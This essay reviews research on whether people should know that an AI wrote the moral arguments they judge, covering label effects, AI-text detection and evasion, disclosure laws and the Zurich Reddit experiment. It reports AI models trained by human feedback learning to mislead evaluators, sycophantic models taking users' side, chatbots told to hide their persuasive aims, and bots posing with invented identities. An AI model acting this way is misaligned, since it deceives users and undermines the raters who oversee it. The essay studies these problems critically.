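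Part of the disagreement comes from what each experimenter measured. A question about trust prompts people to think about the adviser and what it might do next, while someone answering a question about a laptop or a bridge is thinking about the dilemma and may pay little attention to the label. A reader can therefore distrust AI in general and still follow its advice in a particular case.

The topic matters because a label can only weaken an influence that exists. In Krügel's experiment, advice about the bridge moved people by around 50 points, which left plenty of room for the source to make a difference, and the AI label seems to have removed a sixth of that shift. A sixth of the 9.74-point shift in the policy experiment would be only 1.6 points, which an experiment of that size could easily miss.

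The effect of an AI label may depend most on the label it is compared with. Myers and Everett compared AI with trained human experts, Landes compared it with a philosopher, and Nahar compared it with an anonymous commenter. Krügel's label, "moral advisor," didn't specify whether the advisor was human. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them, but more than they trusted distant people. So an AI label could look harmful or helpful depending on which human the experimenter chose for comparison.

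Even that ranking isn't universal, since Nahar's readers trusted an unknown human commenter more than an AI. They may have wanted different things from a commenter than from someone they had to rely on personally. The source of an apology like John's also matters because readers are judging the sender's feelings.

Landes, Krügel and Gallegos put human labels on AI writing, so their results may not apply to advice that a person wrote. Meincke and colleagues used both human and AI advice but never labelled either falsely. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the text, an experimenter would need to show human and AI texts under both labels and with no label. If an AI label lowered readers' opinion of human writing as much as of AI writing, readers would be reacting to the label alone. If it lowered their opinion of AI writing more, they might be noticing real faults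 because of the label.

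## Can AI authorship be hidden from a reader?

Removing the label usually hides AI authorship from readers who rarely use language models, but people who often write with these models can recognise the style. An evaluator can hide the source better by rewriting every answer in one style, but this may change the arguments.

### Suspicion as an unofficial label

If a reader thinks an unlabelled answer sounds like ChatGPT, that guess can change their rating as a label could, even if the guess is wrong.

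In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers for an American master's degree in public policy to rate application essays for quality and for how likely an AI was to have written them. Each officer read up to 100 essays, about half of them probably AI-written according to GPTZero, a commercial detector. The officers guessed better than chance, but about a third of the essays they suspected were apparently written by humans.

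The quality rating fell by about 0.11 points for each step on the six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI", or about half a point across the whole scale. This estimate controls for the applicant's record, an automated measure of the essay's quality, and whether an AI had actually written it. Actual authorship made no clear difference to the rating once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

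These officers had a reason to penalise suspected AI use, because the programme prohibited it. They may also have decided that some essays were AI-written because the essays were bad. But *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports a similar pattern among people judging freelancers' writing. When these judges strongly suspected AI use, their willingness to hire the freelancer fell by half, to about 40 out of 100.

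Suppose readers take one point off any answer they suspect an AI wrote. If they suspect 70 per cent of the AI's answers and 30 per cent of the human ones, the AI loses an average of 0.4 points per answer relative to the humans, although nobody saw a label. If they suspect both equally often, the penalty doesn't change the average difference between them, but a person who writes like a machine still loses a point. When readers are wrong more often than right, the penalty falls mainly on humans. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study of poetry in which readers' guesses were 46.6 per cent accurate, so a penalty for suspected AI would have slightly favoured the AI.

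### Who recognises AI writing?

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) gave AI and human news texts almost the same average score when asked about their source, and their accuracy fell after about 30 items. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists similar results for professionals. In the study closest to moral advice, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI answers from experts' answers to newspaper questions about mental health.

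Readers' experience of writing with AI makes a large difference to how well they recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed nine people 30 magazine and newspaper articles and 30 articles that GPT-4o had written for the same titles. Five of the nine often used language models for writing. The table compares the nine readers with 63 university lecturers from the review, who judged academic texts. The last column applies the one-point penalty.

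| Readers | AI texts they suspected | Human texts they suspected | Points the AI would lose relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who don't write with language models | 57% | 52% | 0.05 |
| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Frequent users | 93% | 3% | 0.89 |

Removing the label would hide almost nothing from the frequent users. They read 240 more articles, some of which an AI had paraphrased or written with instructions to avoid its usual habits. By majority vote, they misclassified one article out of 300. Individually they were less reliable. One of them took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and so caught only 59 per cent of the AI articles. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the frequent users, so confidence alone doesn't show who can detect AI writing.

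Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they resembled the first person who did well. The five also judged whole articles, and a few sentences answering a moral question contain fewer clues. In the blind test of GPT-4 against philosophy students, hardly anyone suspected an AI until the researchers mentioned one. But more people now write with these models, so a panel recruited today may be harder to blind than one recruited in 2023.

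### Can software tell?

The best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written by people before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4 per cent), mostly fiction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages.

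Detectors miss more AI text when someone tries to disguise it. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly everything that three current models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent of the text, and at least 24 per cent in scientific writing. Pangram's maker advertises 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). That figure is therefore a poor guide to how well Pangram detects imitations.

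The accuracy of detection also depends on the tool. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text in tests by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. Chicago Booth adds that even the commercial tools were less accurate on passages of under 50 words, and many of the moral answers in blind tests are not much longer than that. An evaluator can still use a good detector to check whether longer answers carry traces of their source after editing. If it finds any, an experienced reader might too.

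### Which clues carry content?

Russell and colleagues asked their frequent users to explain each decision. The percentages below are the share of explanations that mentioned each clue. There is no percentage for length or tone, but length was one of the differences readers noticed between GPT-4's answers and the students'.

| Clue | Typical of AI text | What an editor might lose by removing it |
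|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers, or answers of very even length | Reasons and qualifications |
| Vocabulary (53%) | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" | Little, unless the word makes a moral distinction |
| Sentence structure (36%) | "Not only... but also", items in threes | Little, unless the third item is a separate reason |
| Originality (24%) | Safe and unsurprising ideas | The idea itself |
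| Tone | Formal and neutral | Sympathy, or how sure the writer is |

Vocabulary and sentence structure are the easiest features to change without altering the argument. Originality is part of the content, so an editor who made a dull argument surprising would have written a different argument.

Software can often identify which AI model wrote a text even after the text has been reworded. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell which of five models had written a text. It was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was still right 91 per cent of the time after another model had paraphrased the texts, and 92 per cent after they had been translated into Chinese. Summarising the texts reduced its accuracy much more, to 58 per cent. The models' texts evidently differed in content as well as wording.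 However, the software was trained on thousands of examples from each model, which no human rater has been, and it was distinguishing models from one another, not from people.

### What editing does to an argument

Suppose a man has learned that his sister's fiancé is hiding large debts, and asks whether to tell her. An AI might answer like this:

> This is a difficult situation, and your hesitation shows how much you care about them both. However, your sister is making a crucial decision, and she deserves to know about debts that could become partly hers. It may be kinder to give him a week to tell her himself. Ultimately, honesty is not just about facts, but about respect.

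The least intrusive way to hide AI authorship is to match length and format, for example by limiting every answer to 60 words of plain text. This removes the bulleted lists and bold type that make chatbots easy to spot, and prevents answers from getting credit for length alone. It doesn't remove telltale words such as "crucial" or the habit of ending on a maxim, and a writer with four good reasons may have to drop two. In Sun's experiments with a group of four models, limits on length or formatting lowered the software's accuracy only from 96 per cent to 93 and 91 per cent respectively.

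A stronger remedy is to have one editor or model rewrite every answer, human and AI alike:

I think you should tell your sister, because she is deciding whether to marry him and his debts could become partly hers. I'd give him a week to tell her first.

The edit removed the machine-like phrases, but it also removed the sympathy and turned a tentative suggestion about the week into an instruction. The remark about respect may have been padding, or it may have been a second reason to tell her, one that would apply even if the debts never cost her anything. An editor has to decide which, and the decision affects how good the argument looks.

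Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used this method to compare research proposals by AI and by experts. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. In a small check, expert judges identified the AI's proposals only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Si also read every rewritten human proposal to check that nothing was lost. Paraphrasing did not fool the frequent users in Russell's study, but only the AI's articles were paraphrased there. Rewriting the human texts too gives them the same machine-written style.

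Moral advice is probably harder to rewrite safely than a research plan. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three older language models polish human texts. The core meaning survived, but software that infers an author's traits from their writing tended to find stronger moral concern and less empathy in the polished versions. If human readers react the same way, rewriting could change the qualities that raters of moral advice are asked to compare.

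*RATE* (2024), which presents a method for testing automated judges, offers a partial solution to such accidental changes. The method compares a text the model has rewritten once with a version it has rewritten twice, so that both contain the changes the rewriter tends to make. This is also a good reason to put the AI's answers through the rewriter even if they already seem to be in the right style.

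The most drastic remedy reduces each answer to premises and a conclusion:

1. Your sister is deciding whether to marry him.
2. His debts could become partly hers.
3. People should know about a large financial risk before they accept it.
4. So you should make sure that she knows.

Reducing the answer to a list of premises removes nearly all the style and makes gaps in the reasoning easy to see. But the editor had to write the third premise, which the original only hinted at with "deserves", and a generous editor can make a careless argument look sound. The list also omits the week's grace, which may have been the most useful part of the advice. Raters can judge the list's logic, but not whether the original answer would have helped the brother.

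Hiding the source of a human answer can remove even more from it. Suppose a woman had written, "I kept quiet about my brother-in-law's gambling, and my sister lost her house." Readers often take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, according to research cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), so an editor trying to hide the source might replace her story with "silence about debts can be costly". Readers would then see a general claim instead of firsthand testimony.

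### Adjusting the scores instead

An evaluator can also leave the answers unchanged and correct for style afterwards. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length and formatting of the answers to the ranking calculation, and the order of the models changed.

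The method, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) sets out in detail, estimates what voters would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. In simplified form, with length as the only feature of style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

The weight w, estimated from all the votes, measures how much voters favour longer answers. Suppose w is 1, and an AI's answer of 120 words beats a person's answer of 80 words in 60 per cent of votes. The length term is 40/200 = 0.2. Subtracting it from 0.41, the log-odds of 60 per cent, leaves 0.21, so the AI's expected share of votes at equal length is about 55 per cent.

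This correction avoids editing mistakes, but it adjusts only for features that someone has measured. Readers still see the original style, so they can recognise an AI and mark it down. If the longer answer won because it contained another good reason, the correction also takes away credit it earned. Arena, which now runs the ranking, gives a similar warning about its later correction for emotional tone, since better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone. In moral advice, kindness may be part of what makes an answer good.

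### Asking readers what they guessed

Whichever remedy a study uses, it should report whether the blinding worked. Researchers should ask readers who or what wrote each answer, and how confident they are, only after they have finished all their ratings, so that the question can't make them suspicious while rating. The report should give both the share of AI answers and the share of human answers that readers attributed to an AI, because a single accuracy figure can hide a tendency to suspect that every answer is AI-written. Preferably, it should also give separate figures for readers who often write with language models.

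Evaluators should also report the ratings separately for answers that readers guessed were written by an AI and answers they guessed were written by a human. In this invented example, readers think an AI wrote 70 per cent of the AI's answers and 30 per cent of the human ones.

| True source | Rating when readers guessed AI | Rating when readers guessed human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.18 |
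| Human | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.22 |

Overall, the human answers scored slightly higher. But the AI's answers scored 0.2 points higher both among answers that readers attributed to an AI and among those they attributed to people. The AI's overall average is lower only because readers attributed its answers to an AI more often, and answers attributed to an AI received lower scores.

The split is harder to interpret if readers guessed "AI" because they disliked an answer, as the admissions officers may have done. Confident guesses deserve more attention, since a reader who was sure of the source probably noticed it before rating the answer. Researchers could also ask a second group to guess the sources without rating anything, then check whether the first group gave lower ratings to the answers the second group suspected most. The second group may still suspect bad answers more than good ones, but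 the raters' opinions could not have shaped its guesses.

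## Do AI disclosure laws leave room for blind assessment?

Disclosure laws, which require people to be told when an AI system produced what they are reading or hearing, mostly allow researchers to hide the source from a panel that has agreed to judge without knowing it. They leave less room for blind assessment on a public website, and hardly any where people are talking to a chatbot they might mistake for a person.

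### Europe's three duties

The most detailed rules are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. The article distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work. The table gives the three duties that matter most for written arguments, taken from the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

| What the AI system does | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
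|---|---|---|---|
| Talks directly with people | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The system only does standard editing |
| Writes text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Tell readers that an AI generated or altered the text | A human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

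People must get this information no later than their first contact with the chatbot or the text. Unless an exception applies, a website that waits until readers have voted to reveal the author does so too late. Someone who posts an AI-written argument in a purely private capacity isn't a deployer and has no duty to label it.

All three duties were in force by December 2026. They began to apply on 2 August, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to start marking their output. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the other two duties had no such grace period. Breaking any of them can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

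The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. In June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling. Companies don't have to sign it, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to comply.

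Readers can't see the machine-readable mark, so it needn't spoil a blind test, though a rater could paste an answer into a provider's detection tool. According to William Fry, the code doesn't require providers to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4's answers in the test against philosophy students averaged only about 100 tokens, at the usual four characters per token, so answers like those might carry no watermark. With longer answers, having one model rewrite everything may have an extra benefit, because the human answers could then carry the same mark as the AI's.

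### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more text than Europe's. AI services must put a visible label on chatbot text and other content that might confuse the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. But a provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, as long as the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Anyone who then posts the content on an online platform must declare that an AI generated it. A Chinese researcher could therefore obtain answers without visible labels for a closed panel, but couldn't post them publicly without a declaration, even after a human editor had approved them.

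California's main disclosure laws would not stop a researcher from showing people an unlabelled AI-written moral argument. The state's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids passing off a bot as human to sell people something or influence their vote. A law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The California AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment postponed to August 2026, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

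### A panel that has agreed to wait

Suppose a European university recruits 300 people to rate written answers to moral questions, and an AI wrote half of the answers. The chatbot duty doesn't apply because the raters never exchange messages with the AI. The duty to label published text doesn't apply either if only the invited raters can read the answers. The European Commission counts a text as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access it, which excludes a closed group.

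The AI Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. The Commission gives an example close to a moral Turing test. Researchers who build a system to find out whether people can tell it from a human in conversation don't have to disclose that it is an AI, unless they also offer it for another purpose. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a study that uses a commercial model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't develop solely for research, though the study's own website and instructions to the model might qualify.

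Even where the law allows researchers to withhold the source, research ethics normally requires them to get consent first. In *delayed disclosure with consent*, researchers tell people beforehand that they will hold back some information until the end. After those who agree have made their judgments, the researchers reveal what they withheld and why, and ideally let anyone who objects withdraw their answers. American federal research rules allow something similar. Certain brief, harmless studies can skip full ethical review even if they mislead participants, as long as the participants have agreed in advance to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it.

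The wording of the first notice has to balance candor against keeping raters blind. "Some of these answers may come from an AI" is more candid, but it invites raters to guess which ones. "We will tell you who wrote these answers after you have rated them" gives less away and is still true, because it withholds information without stating anything false. The experimenters who put human labels on AI-written advice needed a stronger justification, because they led participants to believe something untrue.

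In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot secretly instructed to take their side. The participants had consented to the study, and Stanford's ethics board had approved it. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's support was part of the experiment, not a judgment of what they had done. Without that explanation, someone who had been in the wrong might have gone home feeling vindicated.

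### A public website

Suppose a European newspaper's website prints two unsigned arguments about assisted dying, one by a columnist and one by an AI, and asks readers to vote before it names the authors. Anyone can read them and the subject is clearly of public interest, so the AI's argument needs a label from the start. A general notice that the site uses AI wouldn't be enough, because readers must be told about each AI-written text. The newspaper would have to label even an AI answer from 2023, because text generated before August 2026 still needs a label if someone publishes it later.

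The newspaper could use the exception for human review. Under the European Commission's interpretation, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI isn't enough. A person or company must also take legal responsibility for the publication, with contact details that readers can easily find. The exception lapses if an AI substantively rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, so an evaluator who wants to disguise the AI's style would have to do so before the review.

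*Label Me This* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Jones Walker, describes this exception as a way to avoid labelling on the condition that a human takes real responsibility for accuracy. That condition is reasonable for blind assessment, because readers who can't see the author can still hold somebody responsible if the argument rests on an invented statistic. But if an editor corrects the statistic, readers are then judging the joint work of an AI and an editor. To keep the comparison fair, the editor should apply the same checks to the columnist, and reject faulty arguments instead of repairing them.

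The exception doesn't cover a live chatbot. If the newspaper let readers discuss assisted dying with an unnamed partner who might be a columnist or an AI, the AI would have to identify itself at the start. Calling it an "assistant" would be too vague. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem because its visitors know that both answers come from AI models, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to say which model wrote which answer.

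Labels could also make blind tests harder. Jones Walker points to research on misinformation warnings in which readers found stories without a warning more credible when other stories carried one. If the same happens with AI labels, people used to seeing them will assume a human wrote an unlabelled argument. Leaving off the label would then have the same effect as labelling the argument human-written, which in Nahar's experiment made readers much more lenient about fallacies. Nobody has shown that this happens with AI labels, but organisers can guard against it by telling readers that they have withheld the authors' names.

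### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview without users' consent. On this Reddit forum, which has 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, to tailor the argument to them.

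The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The moderators objected that the team had manipulated people who had come to talk to other people, had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and had begun tailoring arguments to individuals without going back to the university's ethics committee. The committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

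The researchers said that people who knew about the experiment wouldn't have behaved naturally, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI could be before someone used it maliciously. They also said that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content before posting. They apologised for the disruption but maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks. According to a draft of their results, the AI comments changed minds at three to six times the human rate. After the protests, they decided not to publish.

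The argument that people behave differently when they know they are in a study doesn't justify the invented biographies, though it is serious and applies to every consenting panel. A comment that begins "As a rape survivor" offers testimony that no survivor gave. Supplying a false source, as the team did, is quite different from hiding a true one. It also damaged the team's experiment, because nobody can tell how much of the comments' success came from good arguments and how much from invented experiences.

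OpenAI had already used a less intrusive method, testing its models on arguments from the same forum by showing them to paid raters without posting anything. This method can show whether people find an AI's arguments persuasive, though not what happens in a real conversation between strangers.

The EU's new AI Act might not have stopped the Zurich team. The university is in Switzerland, but the Act can apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use a system's output. The European Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves, and it doesn't exempt a provider merely because a human could have intervened. A person has to review the message properly and send it as the one who is really conducting the conversation. The Zurich comments would probably fail that test, but the team could argue that the Act didn't cover its bots because they existed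 solely for research. The research exclusion doesn't mention consent. It does leave research ethics and data protection law in place, and data protection law might have been the bigger obstacle, since the team had software infer strangers' ethnicity and politics.

The table gives a rough answer to whether each law lets an organiser reveal an AI's authorship only after people have judged its arguments.

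| Case | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invited panel rates written answers | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A public website asks readers to judge written answers | If a human has reviewed them and a publisher takes responsibility, or if the subject isn't of public interest | No | Usually |
| Bots argue on a public forum | Only if the research exclusion applies | No | Usually, unless they are selling something or seeking votes |

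The Zurich bots would probably have been legal in California, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election. Chinese law permits less, but the people on the forum had the same reason to object under either law.

### Do the notices protect people?

If an AI notice protected people from manipulation, delaying it would leave them exposed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether a notice has this effect in the week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a public policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner throughout. The third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would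 support, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out a larger effect. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Almost everyone in the second group remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. It probably failed because they already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98 or 99 per cent said they had been talking to one, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label thought they remembered one. The result is therefore good evidence that an AI notice does little for people who already know, but we can't infer from it what a notice would have done for the Reddit users, who thought they were arguing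 with a rape survivor or a counsellor.

People did learn something new from the instructions, which was that the chatbot would present only one side. That is useful to know, just as it is useful to know that a car dealer wants a high price. But the third group also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which piece of information made the difference. People might have reacted less strongly to a plain statement that the chatbot supported the policy. It is also unclear whether seeing the instructions improved their judgment. The chatbot had been told to use facts and evidence, and anyone who dismissed a true and relevant fact because of its source would have ended up worse informed.

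For a blind assessment, the experiment suggests hiding who wrote an argument while disclosing that the writer had orders to defend one side.

Ibrahim and colleagues found less benefit from warnings about flattery. They studied 2,610 people using a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. Above the chatbot, people saw either no banner, a banner saying it was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The plain AI banner made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to use it again, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been in the quarrel, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

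The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their results only partly support this. The two warnings each lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the effects on perceived objectivity are statistically significant, but the others are almost as large, and the true effect on people's belief that they had been right could be as large as 0.2. The evidence for the researchers' conclusion is stronger for people's willingness to make amends, at least with the sterner warning, which is unlikely to have raised it by more than 0.09.

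The warnings were also vaguer than the notice that worked in the other experiment. Someone who reads "It may agree with you" can still think that the chatbot agrees this time because they are right. Telling people that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat their actions as justified, whatever they had done, would be a fairer comparison with showing people the policy chatbot's instructions.

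## Should people know an AI gave a moral verdict when they judge it?

People should usually judge a moral argument before they learn that an AI wrote it, but they should know who wrote it before they act on it. A verdict given without reasons is an exception, because people can judge it only by its source.

### Why hide the source?

Myers and Everett found that people trusted the same moral advice less when they thought it came from an AI. Nahar and colleagues found that labeling a text as human-written made readers more lenient about its fallacies. The second finding is the better reason for hiding the source, because distrust of an adviser can be reasonable, but a fallacy is equally bad whoever commits it.

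Labels can also stop people from learning how well an AI reasons. Suppose an AI system reasoned better than most people about promises. Readers who marked down everything with an AI label would never find out, and might take their low ratings as proof that AI reasons badly.

That danger seems real but limited. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice written by people and by a language model. About half saw the advice labeled as AI-written and the rest saw it labeled as human-written, regardless of who wrote it. The model's advice averaged 4.05 for quality and the human advice 3.46. Changing the label from human to AI lowered the average rating from 3.91 to 3.60. If these effects simply add up, truthful labels would cut the model's lead from 0.59 points to 0.28 without reversing it. Readers can apparently still recognize better advice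 despite the label if the difference is large enough, but labels can reverse a closer result, as when truthful labels turned GPT-4's narrow lead over Appiah into a narrow loss.

### Why show it?

A popular AI system with a blind spot can mislead millions of people, while a columnist with the same blind spot misleads only her readers. The system's reach can also make a second opinion less informative, because both opinions may come from the same source, though it doesn't make any single argument worse. Suppose two friends each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. If both are repeating a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is still only 80 per cent. Someone who doesn't know that both answers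 came from the chatbot will treat them as two independent opinions.

The developer may also have a stake in the verdict. For example, an AI company's model might argue that it is fair to train AI systems on novels without paying the novelists. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that suppliers could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. A reader with one unsigned argument can't tell what the same model would have refused to write.

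It is also unclear who answers for an AI's verdict. Readers can hold a columnist to what she wrote, and she may have to face somebody who followed her advice. A publisher can take legal responsibility for an AI's text even if nobody there believes it. People therefore need to know that a verdict came from an AI before they act on it, but they don't need to know this to judge its reasoning.

Claims of experience are harder to deal with, because readers take a chatbot's invented memory for real testimony when the source is hidden. A label may not fully correct this. In the study of empathic advice, an AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy only from 3.41 to 3.08, though participants may have been rating the wording rather than anyone's feelings. Organisers of a blind test should leave out claims of experience unless somebody has verified them.

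### Can a model learn to sound right?

The most serious objection to blind rating is that developers already train models on something very like it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model to score well with the second. Raters who can't tell a right answer from one that only seems right give high scores to both.

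Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes wrong answers more convincing. A small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, without knowing whether the argument came from the model before or after training. In one version of the experiment, training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 percentage points but hardly improved the model's accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

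The experiment used a model that was small even for 2024 and gave people only three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words, so it doesn't show how often current models mislead careful readers. But Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because the questions had known answers. If the same training made moral advice more convincing but no sounder, the ratings would rise, and nobody would have an answer key to show that the advice hadn't improved.

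This argument for an AI label is weaker than it appears, because the evaluators knew they were checking a model's output and it still misled them. Knowing that the developer had trained the model to win approval might have helped them more.

Approval training can also reward flattery. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models posts whose writers the forum had judged at fault. On average, the models told the writers they weren't at fault in 51 per cent of cases. Participants in two experiments rated flattering responses about 9 per cent higher in quality than responses that didn't take their side. In one experiment, participants only imagined being in the quarrel. Blind panellists should therefore have no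 stake in the answer, and organisers shouldn't ask them to put themselves in the questioner's place.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether newer models could persuade people more effectively than experts could. Participants held text conversations about British policy without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave nearly 15p more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

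The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

The AI's arguments may still have been good, since more relevant facts can make a stronger case. Worryingly, though, participants barely noticed false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Mistakes by the fact-checking software would have weakened the correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

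Most of the persuasion wore off. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. That doesn't help someone who makes a decision right after the conversation. The experiments concerned policies and donations, so they don't show how well people judge moral verdicts. But they are a good reason not to treat blind approval as a measure of soundness unless readers have shown they can find the flaws.

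### Three answers to a father

Suppose a father asks whether he may read his teenage daughter's messages. He might get any of these answers:

- **A checkable argument:** "You promised her last month that you wouldn't, nothing has happened since to worry you, and it is wrong to break a promise without a reason. So it would be wrong."
- **An argument with a trusted premise:** "A survey found that teenagers whose parents read their messages stop asking for help when they are in danger. You shouldn't make her less safe, so it would be wrong."
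- **A bare verdict:** "It would be wrong."

The father knows whether he made the promise, but he has to take the survey (invented for this example) on trust. The table shows how strong each argument about the label is in each case.

| Argument | Checkable argument | Trusted premise | Bare verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide:** an AI label costs trust | Strong, since he needs no trust | Weaker, since some distrust may be fair | None, since trust is all he has |
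| **Hide:** a human label protects bad reasoning | Strong | Strong for the reasoning, but not for the survey | None, since there is no reasoning |
| **Hide:** readers can't learn how well AI reasons | Strong | Strong if someone checks the survey | None |
| **Show:** the model may have learned to sound right | Weak if he has time to check | Strong | Strong |
| **Show:** many people may get the same error | Weak | Strong if he seeks a second opinion | Strong |
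| **Show:** the developer has interests | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| **Show:** nobody answers for it | Matters when he acts | Matters when he acts | Strong |
| **Show:** claims of experience may be false | None here | Strong if the premise is an experience | None here |

Hiding the source is clearly better if the father can check the argument and actually does. In practice, he can't check an argument with 37 claims, even if he could look up any one of them.

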